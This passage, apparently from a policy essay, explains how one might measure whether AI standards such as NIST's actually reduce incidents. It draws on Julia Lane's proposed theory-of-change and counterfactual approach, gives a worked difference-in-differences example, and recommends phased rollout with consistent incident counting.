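### How would anyone know that a rule worked?

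NIST has begun to ask the same question about its own standards. It commissioned *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) from Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University. Lane finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards promotes innovation and trust. Very little earlier work examines whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, partly because people often treat publishing a standard as a goal in itself.

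Lane proposes starting with a "theory of change", which sets out how the work on a standard should lead to its goals. For a testing standard, this might be that companies adopt it, find more faults before release and so cause fewer incidents. Evaluators then compare the result with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose companies that adopt it go from 10 serious incidents a year to 6, while similar companies that don't adopt it go from 12 to 10. The estimated effect is

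$$(6-10)-(10-12) = -2$$

The standard prevented two incidents a year on this estimate, although a simple before-and-after comparison would credit it with four.

The estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Lane warns that companies that take part in voluntary standards may differ systematically from those that don't. The adopters may be careful companies that would have improved anyway. Construct validity is also a problem, because a standard that makes companies search harder for incidents could raise the recorded number while the true number falls.

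Frontier developers are an especially hard case because there are so few of them. Six of the largest have just accepted the same commitments with the same deadlines, so comparing them with each other can't show what the commitments achieved. Lane offers the approach as a starting point for discussion, and nobody has yet applied it to standards. NIST therefore asks developers for evidence that their systems are trustworthy, but it has no comparable evidence that its standards make those systems trustworthy.

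Evaluators can't measure the effect of a rule that nobody has tried, so a government that insisted on proof that a rule works before adopting it might wait indefinitely. This weakens the argument for waiting. The government could instead introduce the rule in stages and compare the developers or uses already covered with those not yet covered. Before the first stage, it could require everyone to start counting incidents in the same way. The counting is urgent because a baseline will be hard to reconstruct after the rule takes effect.
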